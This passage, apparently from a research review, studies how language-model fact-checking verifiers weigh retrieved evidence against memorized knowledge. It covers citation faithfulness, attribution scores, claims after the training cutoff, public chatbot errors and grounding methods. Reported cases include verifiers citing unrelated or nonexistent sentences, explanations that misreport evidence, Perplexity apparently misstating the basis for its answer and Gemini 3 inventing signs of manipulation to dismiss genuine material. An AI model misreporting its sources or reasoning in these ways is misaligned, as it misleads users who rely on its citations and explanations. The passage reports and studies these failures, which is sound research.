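Deng and colleagues tested verifiers more directly by deleting evidence. For example, sentence 1 of the evidence supports the FEVER claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. With that sentence deleted, a Llama verifier could still return "supported" and cite sentence 7, which was unrelated. In other cases, verifiers cited nothing or cited a sentence number that did not exist.

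Only the citations to nonexistent sentences are certain to be unfaithful, because an existing sentence that the annotators did not mark may still be evidence. Deng and colleagues do not count how often each kind of citation occurs.

The replacement is also weak evidence about whether the verifier relied on the original citation. The verifier may have relied on sentence 1 when it was present and turned to memory only after it was gone. But the experiment does show that a verifier can produce a citation for a verdict it has no evidence for, so a reader of a single output can't take a citation as a sign that the verifier found support.

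### Measuring how much each passage contributed

A different approach ignores what the verifier cites and estimates each passage's contribution from its behavior. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, did this with LIME and SHAP, two general methods for explaining a model's predictions. They kept the claim fixed, ran the verifier on many different subsets of its evidence, and fitted a sum to the results:

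prediction ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₁ to φₙ are the contributions of the n pieces of evidence, and φ₀ is the part of the prediction that doesn't come from them. Suppose a verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.10 without evidence and 0.90 with one decisive sentence. Then φ₀ is 0.10 and the sentence contributes 0.80. A verifier with the fact stored in its parameters might give 0.80 without the sentence and 0.95 with it, so the same sentence would contribute only 0.15.

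The balance varied widely between verifiers. On AVeriTeC, φ₀ dominated for every label in RoBERTa and GFCE, the two smaller models that Bussotti and colleagues had trained for the task. On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, evidence drove RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts, but its "supported" verdicts came mostly from φ₀, possibly because it labeled a claim "supported" whenever it found nothing against it. Evidence seemed to play a substantial part in Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts, but Bussotti and colleagues treat that result as qualitative because they ran this model on only 100 subsets per claim instead of 500.

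They hoped to distinguish reliance on evidence from reliance on internal knowledge, but they acknowledge that φ₀ combines internal knowledge with the model's default label and any other tendency unrelated to particular pieces of evidence. For a trained classifier such as RoBERTa, φ₀ is at least as likely to come from verbal cues, like those Schuster and colleagues found in FEVER, as from recalled facts.

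Bussotti and colleagues also asked language models to list the evidence that supported their verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best overall at separating useful evidence from irrelevant text. The study counted evidence as useful if human annotators had marked it, so a high score shows that Claude can recognize good evidence, but not that its verdict depended on it.

The scores for individual passages are ambiguous too. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods that, like LIME and SHAP, infer a passage's importance from the effect of removing text. They trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents to control what the models had learned, then compared passages' scores before and after this training.

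After training, three of the four methods tended to give passages lower scores, even though the passages supported the answers just as well. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it contains. Trinh and colleagues also mixed passages from the training documents with passages the models had never seen, and tried to use the scores to tell which were which. The best accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

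That test is a slightly unfair measure of the methods because its labels record whether a passage came from the training documents, not whether the model used its memory or the passage to answer. A model can still use a supplied passage that it saw in training. Even so, the result means that a low contribution score is weak evidence of an unfaithful citation, because the score falls whenever the verifier could have reached the same verdict without the passage.

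### Asking the model where its answer came from

The simplest test is to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, four open models answered short factual questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt, then reported whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. The report never changed when the experimenters removed or replaced the document after the answer, so the models were not producing it by looking back at the document and comparing it with the answer.

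They then copied the internal state a model had built up while processing the question and answer, and put it into another run with identical wording but a different document. The report followed the copied state in every case they counted. These reports therefore draw on something left over from answering and are not just plausible stories invented afterwards.

It is less certain whether the reports are accurate. The experimenters kept only runs in which the original report matched the one they expected. When the document correctly gave Paris as the capital of France, they expected the report "context", although any of these models could have answered from memory. The stored state may record only that a supporting document was available. The study does not establish whether it also records that the model used the document. A citation is correct if the document supports the answer, but it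 is faithful only if the model relied on that document.

### Explanations that must deal with contrary evidence

An override is harder to explain, because at least some of the evidence contradicts the verdict. The explanation can openly reject that evidence, as GPT-4o's did when it said the reference answer about *The Jungle Book* was wrong, and may then be entirely faithful. If it instead omits the contrary evidence or describes it as supporting the verdict, it misleads the reader about both the evidence and the basis for the verdict.

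Hardly any research measures how often verifiers do each of these things. Studies of conflict in fact-checking tend not to collect explanations. Sun and colleagues, for example, told their models to answer only "support" or "refute". Jeripity Venkata examined the written reasoning of models under conflict, and Islam and colleagues measured how much explanations drew on memory, but both used question-answering tasks.

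Studies of fact-checking explanations seldom establish what produced the verdict. *CANDY* (2025), which covers Chinese misinformation, sorts flawed explanations by type and finds that invented facts are the most common fault. Logical inconsistency was 6 percent higher on material that models could have seen in training. *CANDY* takes this as a sign that models struggle to separate internal knowledge from their input, but classifying the finished explanations can't confirm that.

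*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) includes two examples of explanations that misreport the evidence. Both come from a test that deliberately corrupted the model's justifications, so they don't show how often this happens in normal use. In the first, the claim was that the UN had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. The evidence said the region had never been on the agenda, but the model's explanation cited this as proof of the removal, and the verdict was "supported". The second claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment without giving a date, yet the explanation rejected the claim and said she was confirmed on September 26. Barrett was nominated that day, so the model may have misremembered the nomination date as the confirmation date.

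A model can also misreport a document by weakening its content without reversing its meaning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) lists ways this can happen, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims" or adding "supposedly". In a fact-check, such a change could make a passage that refutes the claim look inconclusive.

To measure this properly, researchers would need each model's prior verdict, evidence that contradicts it, people to compare the explanation with that evidence, and cases in which the true source is known. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* builds such cases for factual text by making only one source available at a time, either a document or a fact the model has already recalled.

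Some of these explanations should be easier to catch than a correct but unfaithful citation, because a reader who opens the cited passage will see that it contradicts the verdict. This does not hold when the search returns evidence on both sides. A verifier with the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues measured could then accurately cite a passage that agrees with its parametric knowledge and omit the conflicting evidence. Its explanation would pass any check limited to the cited passage.

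## Claims about events after the training cutoff

Many of the claims people want checked are about recent events. A claim verifier has no parametric knowledge of events after its training cutoff, so it must rely on retrieved evidence. If its verdict follows parametric knowledge anyway, that knowledge is either outdated or missing, and the two cases lead to different errors.

### Outdated facts and missing facts

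Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. A model trained before then has a firm but outdated answer to who the pope is, so before it sees any evidence, it will probably label the claim "Leo XIV is the pope" as "refuted". This is an ordinary knowledge conflict, except that the model's memory was once correct. Marjanović and colleagues found that small models updated changing facts less readily than static ones, so we can't assume that retrieved evidence will easily override such facts.

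In other cases the model has no relevant memory. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o an image and a claim that it showed Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, being pulled into a car after a gunman had wounded him. The shooting took place in May 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's cutoff. Without a search, the model should have answered "not enough information". When told to reason step by step, it refuted the claim because it had no supporting evidence.

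It is sometimes reasonable for a model to judge a claim false because its training data contained no report of the event. If the data contained no report of a prime minister being shot in 1995, the shooting probably didn't happen, because such an event would almost certainly have been mentioned. The same inference fails for events after the cutoff, and without today's date, a model can't easily distinguish the two cases.

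A verifier that still refutes a true claim after reading good evidence meets the definition of an override, whether or not its parametric memory holds a fact that contradicts the claim. If it holds no such fact, the verdict comes only from a tendency to reject unfamiliar claims.

This tendency does less harm when the claim is false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to judge AI-written false claims about events after its cutoff and to name the basis for each verdict. For 122 of the 240 claims in the main evaluation, the model named general knowledge, such as that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. It reported no reliable basis for 108, a familiar conspiracy pattern for 9, and a specific remembered fact for only 1. These self-reports may be inaccurate, but they suggest that a model can often reject a false claim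 about a new event without knowing anything about the event. General knowledge is less helpful for confirming a true claim, since many plausible things never happen.

### Why a cutoff date is only approximate

A model's knowledge rarely stops on one day, although developers often state a single cutoff date. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so training data contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. Later training can also add newer facts.

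*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' training cutoffs by asking them about dated events and looking for points at which their performance changes abruptly. Most models had one or two such points, and Mixtral-8x22B had three. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had none because it did poorly throughout the period tested.

A model with a clear cutoff can still correctly answer some questions about later events. In *LLMLagBench*, one model earned the maximum score on 20 of 252 such questions. The benchmark was meant to exclude questions that a model could answer from general knowledge or published schedules, but the paper acknowledges that some may still be answerable by inference and that its grading sometimes errs.

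Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o-mini, whose training cutoff is October 2023, correctly accepted a claim that Everton had played its last match at Goodison Park on May 18, 2025. Its verdict was a forecast based on the football club's announced move to a new stadium and the usual end of the season. They call this a hallucination because the model could not have known the date.

Testing what a model knows about each event is therefore safer than relying on its stated cutoff date. The misinformation playbook study did this and kept eight events, excluding 12 other candidates because GPT-4o-mini already had reliable knowledge of them.

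Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemma 3-4B declined only 13 percent of these questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent. A verifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash might therefore abstain on new claims if its prompt allows that, but it would have to guess if the prompt offered only two labels.

### Why accuracy on old claims does not carry over

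Suppose a verifier follows its memory on 40 percent of claims and its evidence on the other 60 percent. Let m be the share of claims on which it follows memory, k the accuracy of its memory, and q the accuracy of the verdicts it reaches from evidence. Its overall accuracy is

A = m·k + (1 − m)·q

In this invented example, evidence leads to the right verdict 95 percent of the time. Memory is right about 90 percent of the old claims but only 20 percent of the new ones:

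- Old claims: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.93
- New claims: 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.65

A verifier that always followed its evidence would score 0.95 on both sets. The two verifiers differ by only 2 points on the old claims but by 30 points on the new ones. An old benchmark can't measure how often a verifier follows its memory if memory and evidence are about equally accurate on its claims.

The verifier's score on new claims also depends on how many of them are true. Suppose it has no stored information about the new events and refutes by default whenever it follows memory. Then k is 0 for true claims and 1 for false ones, so it would score 0.57 on a benchmark of true claims and 0.97 on one of false claims.

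### Benchmarks split by the cutoff

Braun and colleagues built ClaimReview2024+ to test fact-checking on claims that GPT-4o could not have seen in training. It contains 300 claims, 140 of which include an image, from professional fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025. Some are about older events that fact-checkers had revisited.

DEFAME searches the web for text and images, writes a report on what it finds, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4o using only its parametric knowledge. AVeriTeC, a dataset of older claims, serves as the comparison.

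| System | AVeriTeC | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 62.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o from memory, with reasoning | 61.0% | 31.4% |
| DEFAME with GPT-4o | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| DEFAME with GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| DEFAME with Llama 4 Scout | 67.0% | 48.8% |

Without search, GPT-4o's accuracy was 27 points lower on ClaimReview2024+ than on AVeriTeC, but this gap overstates how much less it knew about the newer claims. In AVeriTeC, 305 of the 500 claims are labeled "refuted", so always giving that answer would score 61.0 percent, almost the same as GPT-4o. On ClaimReview2024+, it would score only 43.0 percent. GPT-4o also sometimes answered that it lacked evidence, which is sensible for an unfamiliar event, but that answer counts as correct for only 21 of the 300 claims in ClaimReview2024+.

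DEFAME with GPT-4o did almost equally well on both sets. If evidence were equally useful on both, the formula would give an estimate of how often its verdicts followed memory:

m = (70.5 − 69.7) / (62.1 − 35.2) = 0.03

That would be a low rate, but the assumption is doubtful. The system searched a fixed collection containing the necessary evidence for AVeriTeC, but it searched the live web for ClaimReview2024+. Better evidence on the newer set could hide a greater reliance on memory.

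Braun and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes the system less dependent on when its underlying model was trained. Their results support this for GPT-4o, but accuracy fell by 21 points with GPT-4o mini and by 18 with Llama 4 Scout, although both used the same search tools. These models may have relied more on memory, or they may have been worse at planning searches and interpreting images. Braun and colleagues don't report how either model did without search, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

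Other comparisons disagree about whether models do better or worse on newer claims. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp decline in performance between claims from before 2024 and claims from after the start of 2025. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.57 percent on claims before its cutoff to 80.45 percent on later ones, and GPT-3.5's rose from 66.05 to 79.75 percent. The paper suggests that further training with human feedback may have helped. A simpler possibility is that the later claims were easier or more often false. If more of them were false, a model that tends to label claims false would be more accurate without knowing anything about the events.

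*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) uses a design that largely removes this problem. It pairs each true news item with a falsified version, and gives credit only if the model judges both correctly. As with the paired evidence in VitaminC, giving the same verdict every time earns nothing. The study then measures the difference between strict accuracy before and after the cutoff:

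δ = | s(before) − s(after) |

Because δ uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, so the two scores still need to be reported separately. The same pairing would be useful for testing verifiers that are given evidence.

### PAVE's results on new events

Sun and colleagues used a second part of PAVE to test whether a verifier will accept evidence about an event its training didn't cover, which claim-only tests can't show. They took claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages for 2024 and 2025, with evidence from the related Wikipedia references. They kept only the 3,995 claims that the models judged wrongly without evidence. All of these claims were true, so every prior verdict was a mistaken "refute" that the evidence was meant to change to "support".

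The table again separates confident errors from uncertain ones. The last column gives the corresponding error rate on older claims, from PAVE's main test.

| Model | Confident errors corrected | Uncertain errors corrected | Still wrong, new claims | Still wrong, older claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 94.8% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.9% | 79.4% | 11.5% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.6% | 68.3% | 42.8% | 57% |
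| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 68.3% | 44.0% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.8% | 40.5% | 63.7% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 24.4% | 73.6% | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 24.4% | 27.5% | 75.5% | 47% |

Five of the seven models corrected their errors more often on new claims than on older ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept new knowledge more readily than they revise wrong beliefs, except for Gemini and Phi-4, which are more cautious. They cite the odds of a correction as support, but some of the printed odds are wrong. For example, they give odds of 9.23 for GPT-4o-mini's uncertain errors, but the correction rate of 68.25 percent corresponds to odds of about 2.15. The correction rates are more reliable because they agree with the rest of the table.

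Phi-4's results also show that a model can give a consistent verdict without having stored a relevant fact. Phi-4 was confident in 95 percent of its wrong verdicts on new claims, but in only about a third of its wrong verdicts on older ones. It can't have stored facts about events after its training, so the consistency probably reflects a tendency to refute claims. Removing the claims that Phi-4 got right without evidence may have strengthened this pattern, because claims on which its verdicts varied were more likely to be removed.

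### Why the error rates are hard to interpret

Every claim in the test is true, so Gemini's 73.6 percent error rate could mean either that it overrode correct evidence with what it remembered or that it refutes most claims whatever it reads. For the same reason, Llama3-8B would score very well if it answered "support" whenever the prompt included a passage. A fair test would also include false claims about the same events.

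Because of the filter, these rates also can't be used to estimate error on new claims in general. Suppose Gemini judged 1,000 new claims and got 400 right without evidence. PAVE would test only the other 600, and at an error rate of 73.6 percent, Gemini would get about 442 of them wrong. If it kept its correct verdicts on the 400, its error rate over all the claims would be 44 percent. Sun and colleagues removed the claims a model got right without evidence because they could not tell whether those answers came from valid reasoning or hallucination.

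The evidence may be the most serious problem. Sun and colleagues print four examples of new claims with their evidence, and in each one the evidence covers only part of the claim:

- One claim says that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in the final of the Club World Cup. The evidence names the finalists, the date and the stadium, but not the winner.
- Another says that Myanmar's military government ended the state of emergency. The evidence mentions only its plans for an election.
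- A third says that Malta's new president had taken office. The evidence says that she was the only nominee.
- The last is about an Israeli hostage and air strikes in Gaza and southern Lebanon. The evidence describes a ceasefire in Lebanon and later attacks there, without mentioning the hostage or the Gaza strike.

Under FEVER's rule, all four should be labelled "not enough information", but PAVE allows only "support" and "refute". A model that doesn't support a claim on partial evidence may be assessing the evidence more carefully than one that does. If many of the 3,995 claims have evidence like this, Llama3-8B's 2.7 percent error rate may partly reflect a tendency to accept claims too easily, and Gemini's 73.6 percent may be partly due to caution. *LLMLagBench* supports this explanation for Gemini, since Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always declined to answer questions about later events when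 it had the option.

There is also some doubt about which events were new to which models. Sun and colleagues say they kept only claims that were new to all seven, but they mark the example from Malta, dated April 2024, as new only to Mistral-7B.

The test shows that models given the same prompt differ greatly in how they respond to evidence about new events. To find out how many of the errors are overrides, researchers would need to check that each passage supports the whole claim, add false claims, and let the models abstain.

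Lee and colleagues avoided the problem of partial evidence by using short reference answers. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 97.1 to 64.3 percent when they replaced the reference with a random answer, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6 to 95.1 percent. The replacements were wrong answers rather than real updates, so these results are only indirect evidence about new events. Still, they suggest that PAVE's results for models of GPT-4o's generation may not hold for later ones.

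### When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture

Chatbots have publicly denied several real events, and news reports often blame the training cutoff. A denial is an override only if the system had contrary evidence in its input, which rules out cases where it never searched.

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, *WIRED* asked several chatbots why this had happened. According to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the idea to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also rejected the premise. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question correctly.

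*WIRED* described the errors as expected behavior, because the ChatGPT model's training data ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers suspect that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. It most likely didn't search on the day itself, though their test doesn't prove this. If it didn't, its denial was not an override, because it had no retrieved evidence to override.

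Perplexity's case is less clear. A spokesperson told *WIRED* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer computing resources, which could have led it to answer from old data. The answer said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that no credible reporting supported the premise. If Perplexity had not checked the latest reports, it misdescribed the basis for its answer, much as Llama did in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment when it reported a thorough search it could not have made.

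### When Gemini 3 rejected news from 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18, the model accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but it called them fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy then realized that he "forgot to turn on the 'Google Search' tool" (BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*). Once he turned it on, Gemini checked the headlines and accepted the date.

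This is closer to an override than the Maduro case. Gemini had not searched, but it rejected contrary evidence in its input. It had some reason to be suspicious, since users can easily fake articles and screenshots. But if the material was genuine, the signs of manipulation it described weren't real, and the reason it gave for rejecting the evidence was false. Gemini had also already committed to a date, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models are less likely to change an answer after committing to it. This was one person's conversation with a chatbot, so it can't show how often a verifier would do the same.

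### Wrong popes and other outdated answers

The most systematic collection of real cases is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in late May and early June 2025. They found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of the answers, and outdated information was one of the most common faults.

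In response to the question "Who is the Pope?", three of the assistants named Francis more than a month after his death. The answers give different clues about whether the assistants had searched:

- ChatGPT cited two pages, one of which was the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. That article was irrelevant, so the citations don't show that ChatGPT had found a page naming the new pope.
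- Gemini cited nothing and advised the user to look for articles on the website of the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Nothing in its answer indicates a search.
- Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and correctly gave the date of his death, but still called him the current pope.

Copilot's answer is the best candidate for an override, because Copilot had apparently retrieved a page reporting that Francis was dead, which should have ruled him out. However, it may instead have combined an old sentence from one source with a newer one from another. The Finnish broadcaster's journalists observed that assistants often mix articles from different dates.

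Gemini made a similar mistake in May 2025, when it described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility although the White House page it cited had the correct information. If that page was in Gemini's context before it answered, its parametric knowledge may have overridden the evidence. But a model can attach a citation after generating an answer, so the citation alone doesn't prove that the page was available when Gemini generated its answer.

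Gemini also denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, although two of them had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. It called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. One version of the answer cited no sources, so Gemini appears to have treated the claim as false because the event was missing from its parametric knowledge, not to have overridden retrieved evidence.

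Retrieval can also produce outdated answers. When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The answer followed its source, which was almost 20 years old. On a medical question, this can mislead a reader as badly as outdated parametric knowledge. Making the system follow its sources more closely would not help unless it also checked their dates.

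## Methods that tie the verdict to the evidence, and when they should

Copilot's answer about bird flu followed its source and was still almost 20 years out of date, so following the evidence does not always serve the reader. Researchers disagree about whether a verifier should always do so. Supporters of strict grounding want it to report only what its evidence shows, so that readers can check the verdict, while supporters of arbitration want it to resist false or planted evidence when its memory is reliable. This choice affects which methods count as improvements, because most methods that prevent harmful overrides also prevent useful ones.

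### Strict grounding or arbitration

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues distinguish a claim's faithfulness to retrieved text from its factual correctness. FEVER's labels record faithfulness, but people who consult a fact-checker usually want to know whether a claim is correct.

The best argument for strict grounding is accountability. If a verdict depends on a cited page, a reader can check the page's author and date and dispute it. An editor who finds a bad source can remove it and run the verifier again. Neither is possible when the verdict comes from the model's parametric knowledge, because there is no source to check or remove. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, take the strictest form of this position, calling a model trustworthy if it answers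 from the supplied text and disregards its parametric knowledge.

A strict verifier fails in the row of the four-case table where memory is right and the evidence is wrong. Given a fabricated article, it must return a false verdict even if the model has memorized the correct fact. Anyone who can plant a page in the search results can then control the verdict.

Arbitration could save those claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that search quality depends on how the query is worded, what the index covers and how fresh the data is. GPT-4.1 can judge simple statements about cities almost perfectly from memory, so it seems wasteful to discard its judgment because of one bad page. But arbitration also allows the model's memory to override evidence wrongly, and the reader cannot check that memory.

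An invented example shows how good the arbitration has to be. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, memory and evidence are both right on 700, only the evidence is right on 150, only memory is right on 100, and neither is right on 50. The last two rows use the correction and persistence rates from PAVE's main test:

| Policy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Always follow the evidence | 850 |
| Always follow memory | 800 |
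| Choose the right source every time | 950 |
| Arbitrate as DeepSeek-V3 did | about 835 |
| Arbitrate as GPT-4o-mini did | about 781 |

DeepSeek-V3 would do slightly worse than a verifier that always followed its evidence, and GPT-4o-mini would do worse than one that ignored it. If the 150 and the 100 were swapped, DeepSeek-V3 would get about 848 right and strict grounding would get 800. Arbitration therefore helps when false evidence is common compared with false memories. PAVE's rates may be too pessimistic because some of its correct evidence was weak, but the 850 for strict grounding is optimistic because it assumes the verifier never misreads a passage.

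A system could report both the verdict from the evidence and the verdict from the model's memory, for example "supported by the evidence found; differs from the model's unsourced memory". If the two differ, the system could search again or request a human check. This needs only one extra run without evidence, but the evidence-based verdict must not draw on memory, or memory counts twice. Arbitration between evidence and memory therefore also benefits from methods that enforce strict grounding. Agreement between the verdicts is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the model may have learned the fact from the same Wikipedia article that the search returned.

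GPT-4 did something similar without being instructed to. When Zhang and colleagues gave it altered passages, it tended to output both the passage's answer and the one memorized in training. They treat this as a failure to disregard memory and report a memorization ratio of 84 percent. Their formula cannot produce that figure, because GPT-4 gave the passage's answer 90 percent of the time, which limits the ratio to 53 percent.

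### Masking names and changing the prompt

One way to suppress a model's memory is to hide the names that seem to trigger it. The Rodney King claim would become "The person A riots took place in the most populous county in place B." If, according to the evidence, the riots took place in place C and place C is the most populous county in place B, the claim still follows without any familiar names.

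*On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (2019) tested masks of this kind on a classifier. Masking raised accuracy by up to 10.6 percentage points when the training and test claims came from different datasets, which implies a rise from about 41 to 52 percent. The best results came from masks that showed which names appeared in both the claim and the evidence. The gain is evidence that the classifier had learned associations with particular names, but not that these associations were remembered facts about the world.

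Masking also removes background knowledge that a verifier needs. If the evidence places a meeting in Lyon and the claim places it in France, the masked text no longer supports the claim. McKenna and colleagues' results suggest a wider problem, since GPT-3.5 recognized fewer true entailments when placeholders replaced the names.

One method changes the prompt and leaves the names in place. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, present the passage as something a man named Bob said, then ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reason that a model can answer a factual question from memory but has to read Bob's words to know what Bob thinks. They also tried adding up to 16 worked examples and an instruction to read the passage.

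The table gives memorization ratios for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions with swapped names. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions the model had answered correctly without a passage, so if it still gives the original answer after the swap, it is probably answering from memory.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Plain prompt | Bob's opinion plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| With true passages | 53.3% | 29.3% |
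| With altered passages | 7.0% | 3.0% |

Examples with altered passages accounted for most of the improvement. Examples with true passages made the problem worse, perhaps because the model could have answered them from memory. This matters for verifiers because their prompts often include ordinary solved cases. The altered examples and the test questions came from the same name-swapping procedure, so the 3.0 percent result may not hold for fluent contrary evidence. Zhou and colleagues did not test claim verification, and a comparable instruction had little effect in McKenna and colleagues' entailment tests.

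### Context-aware decoding

A system can also correct for memory after the model has read the evidence. When Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, it still answered that Argentina had won two. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and amplifies the difference. For a verifier, with claim c, evidence e and possible verdict v, the adjusted score is

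score(v) = (1 + α) · ℓ(v | c, e) − α · ℓ(v | c)

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the verdict and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and Shi and colleagues used 1 for knowledge conflicts. With α = 1, the method squares each verdict's probability with the evidence, divides by its probability without the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

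Suppose a verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 from memory and 0.6 after reading evidence that refutes the claim. Ordinary decoding returns "supported", which is an override. The corrected weights are 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 for "supported" and 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 for "refuted", so "supported" falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.2 and the verdict changes. The table adds two other cases, showing the probability of "supported" each time:

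| Evidence | Memory alone | With evidence | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutes the claim | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Is irrelevant and changes nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Supports the claim in cautious language | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In the last row, memory and evidence both favour "supported", but the evidence makes the model slightly less certain, and the correction wrongly turns that small drop into "refuted". The middle row shows that the method does nothing when evidence is missing, so the model keeps its remembered verdict.

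On questions with swapped names, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that exactly matched the passage's from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. FLAN-T5 11B, already trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent and lost 3 points on the unaltered questions. Shi and colleagues also found that larger models in the OPT family gained more.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested what happens when the document is wrong. They first checked each model's memory by asking about each fact in three wordings. They also propose Adaptive Regime Routing, which can move the answer toward either the document or the model's memory. At each token, it compares the model's highest token probability with and without the document. If the probability is higher with the document, the method amplifies the document's effect. Otherwise,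 it moves the answer back toward memory. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the two probability distributions differ.

Each cell gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding and routing:

| Model | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 / 21.8 / 75.0 | 4.5 / 0.8 / 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 / 70.5 / 88.0 | 5.3 / 0.3 / 22.5 |
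| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 / 25.8 / 85.8 | 1.0 / 0.3 / 15.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 / 66.0 / 84.3 | 1.8 / 0.5 / 17.0 |

The scores below 1 percent in the right-hand column result from always favouring the document. Strict grounding requires a score of 0 there, so by that standard they are not a defect. The left-hand column shows a more serious problem for context-aware decoding, which did worse than ordinary decoding even when the document was right. Much of that loss comes from wording errors. Llama3-8B kept copying the document after giving the answer, and Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". A verifier that outputs a single label would avoid most of these errors, so the harm to verdicts is probably smaller than the table suggests.

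Routing kept more correct memories, but it lost 2 to 4 points in the left-hand column on three of the four models. It relies on confidence, which does not show which source is right. In the worked example, the model is more confident from memory (0.9) than with the refuting evidence (0.6), so routing moves toward memory and gives "supported" a probability of 0.64. Context-aware decoding gives 0.20 from the same inputs. Routing has preserved an override that is harmful if the evidence is sound but useful if it is false.

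Gains on simple conflicts may not carry over to real claims. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models. Prompting, fine-tuning and an intervention on attention heads led models to use the context almost perfectly on one-sentence false statements, but brought no comparable improvement on DRUID's real claims and passages. Averaged over relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages, the net gains on DRUID and Natural Questions were close to zero, because techniques that helped with one kind of passage tended to hurt with another. DRUID is a weak test of irrelevant passages, though, since they make up only about 17 of its 4,302 test cases (0.4 percent).

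### Training on altered evidence

Training can change how a model treats evidence without special prompts or a second run, as training on VitaminC's contrasting evidence did for a fact-checking classifier. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains language models on pairs of answers to the same altered passage, teaching them to prefer the answer that follows the passage over the "stubborn" one that gives the real-world fact. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on synthetic questions, some about passages that contradict common knowledge.

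Zhang and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, on Natural Questions with swapped names. They reward the model when its response contains the substituted answer but not the original, and penalize any other response. Two further penalties discourage repetitive text and large departures from the starting model.

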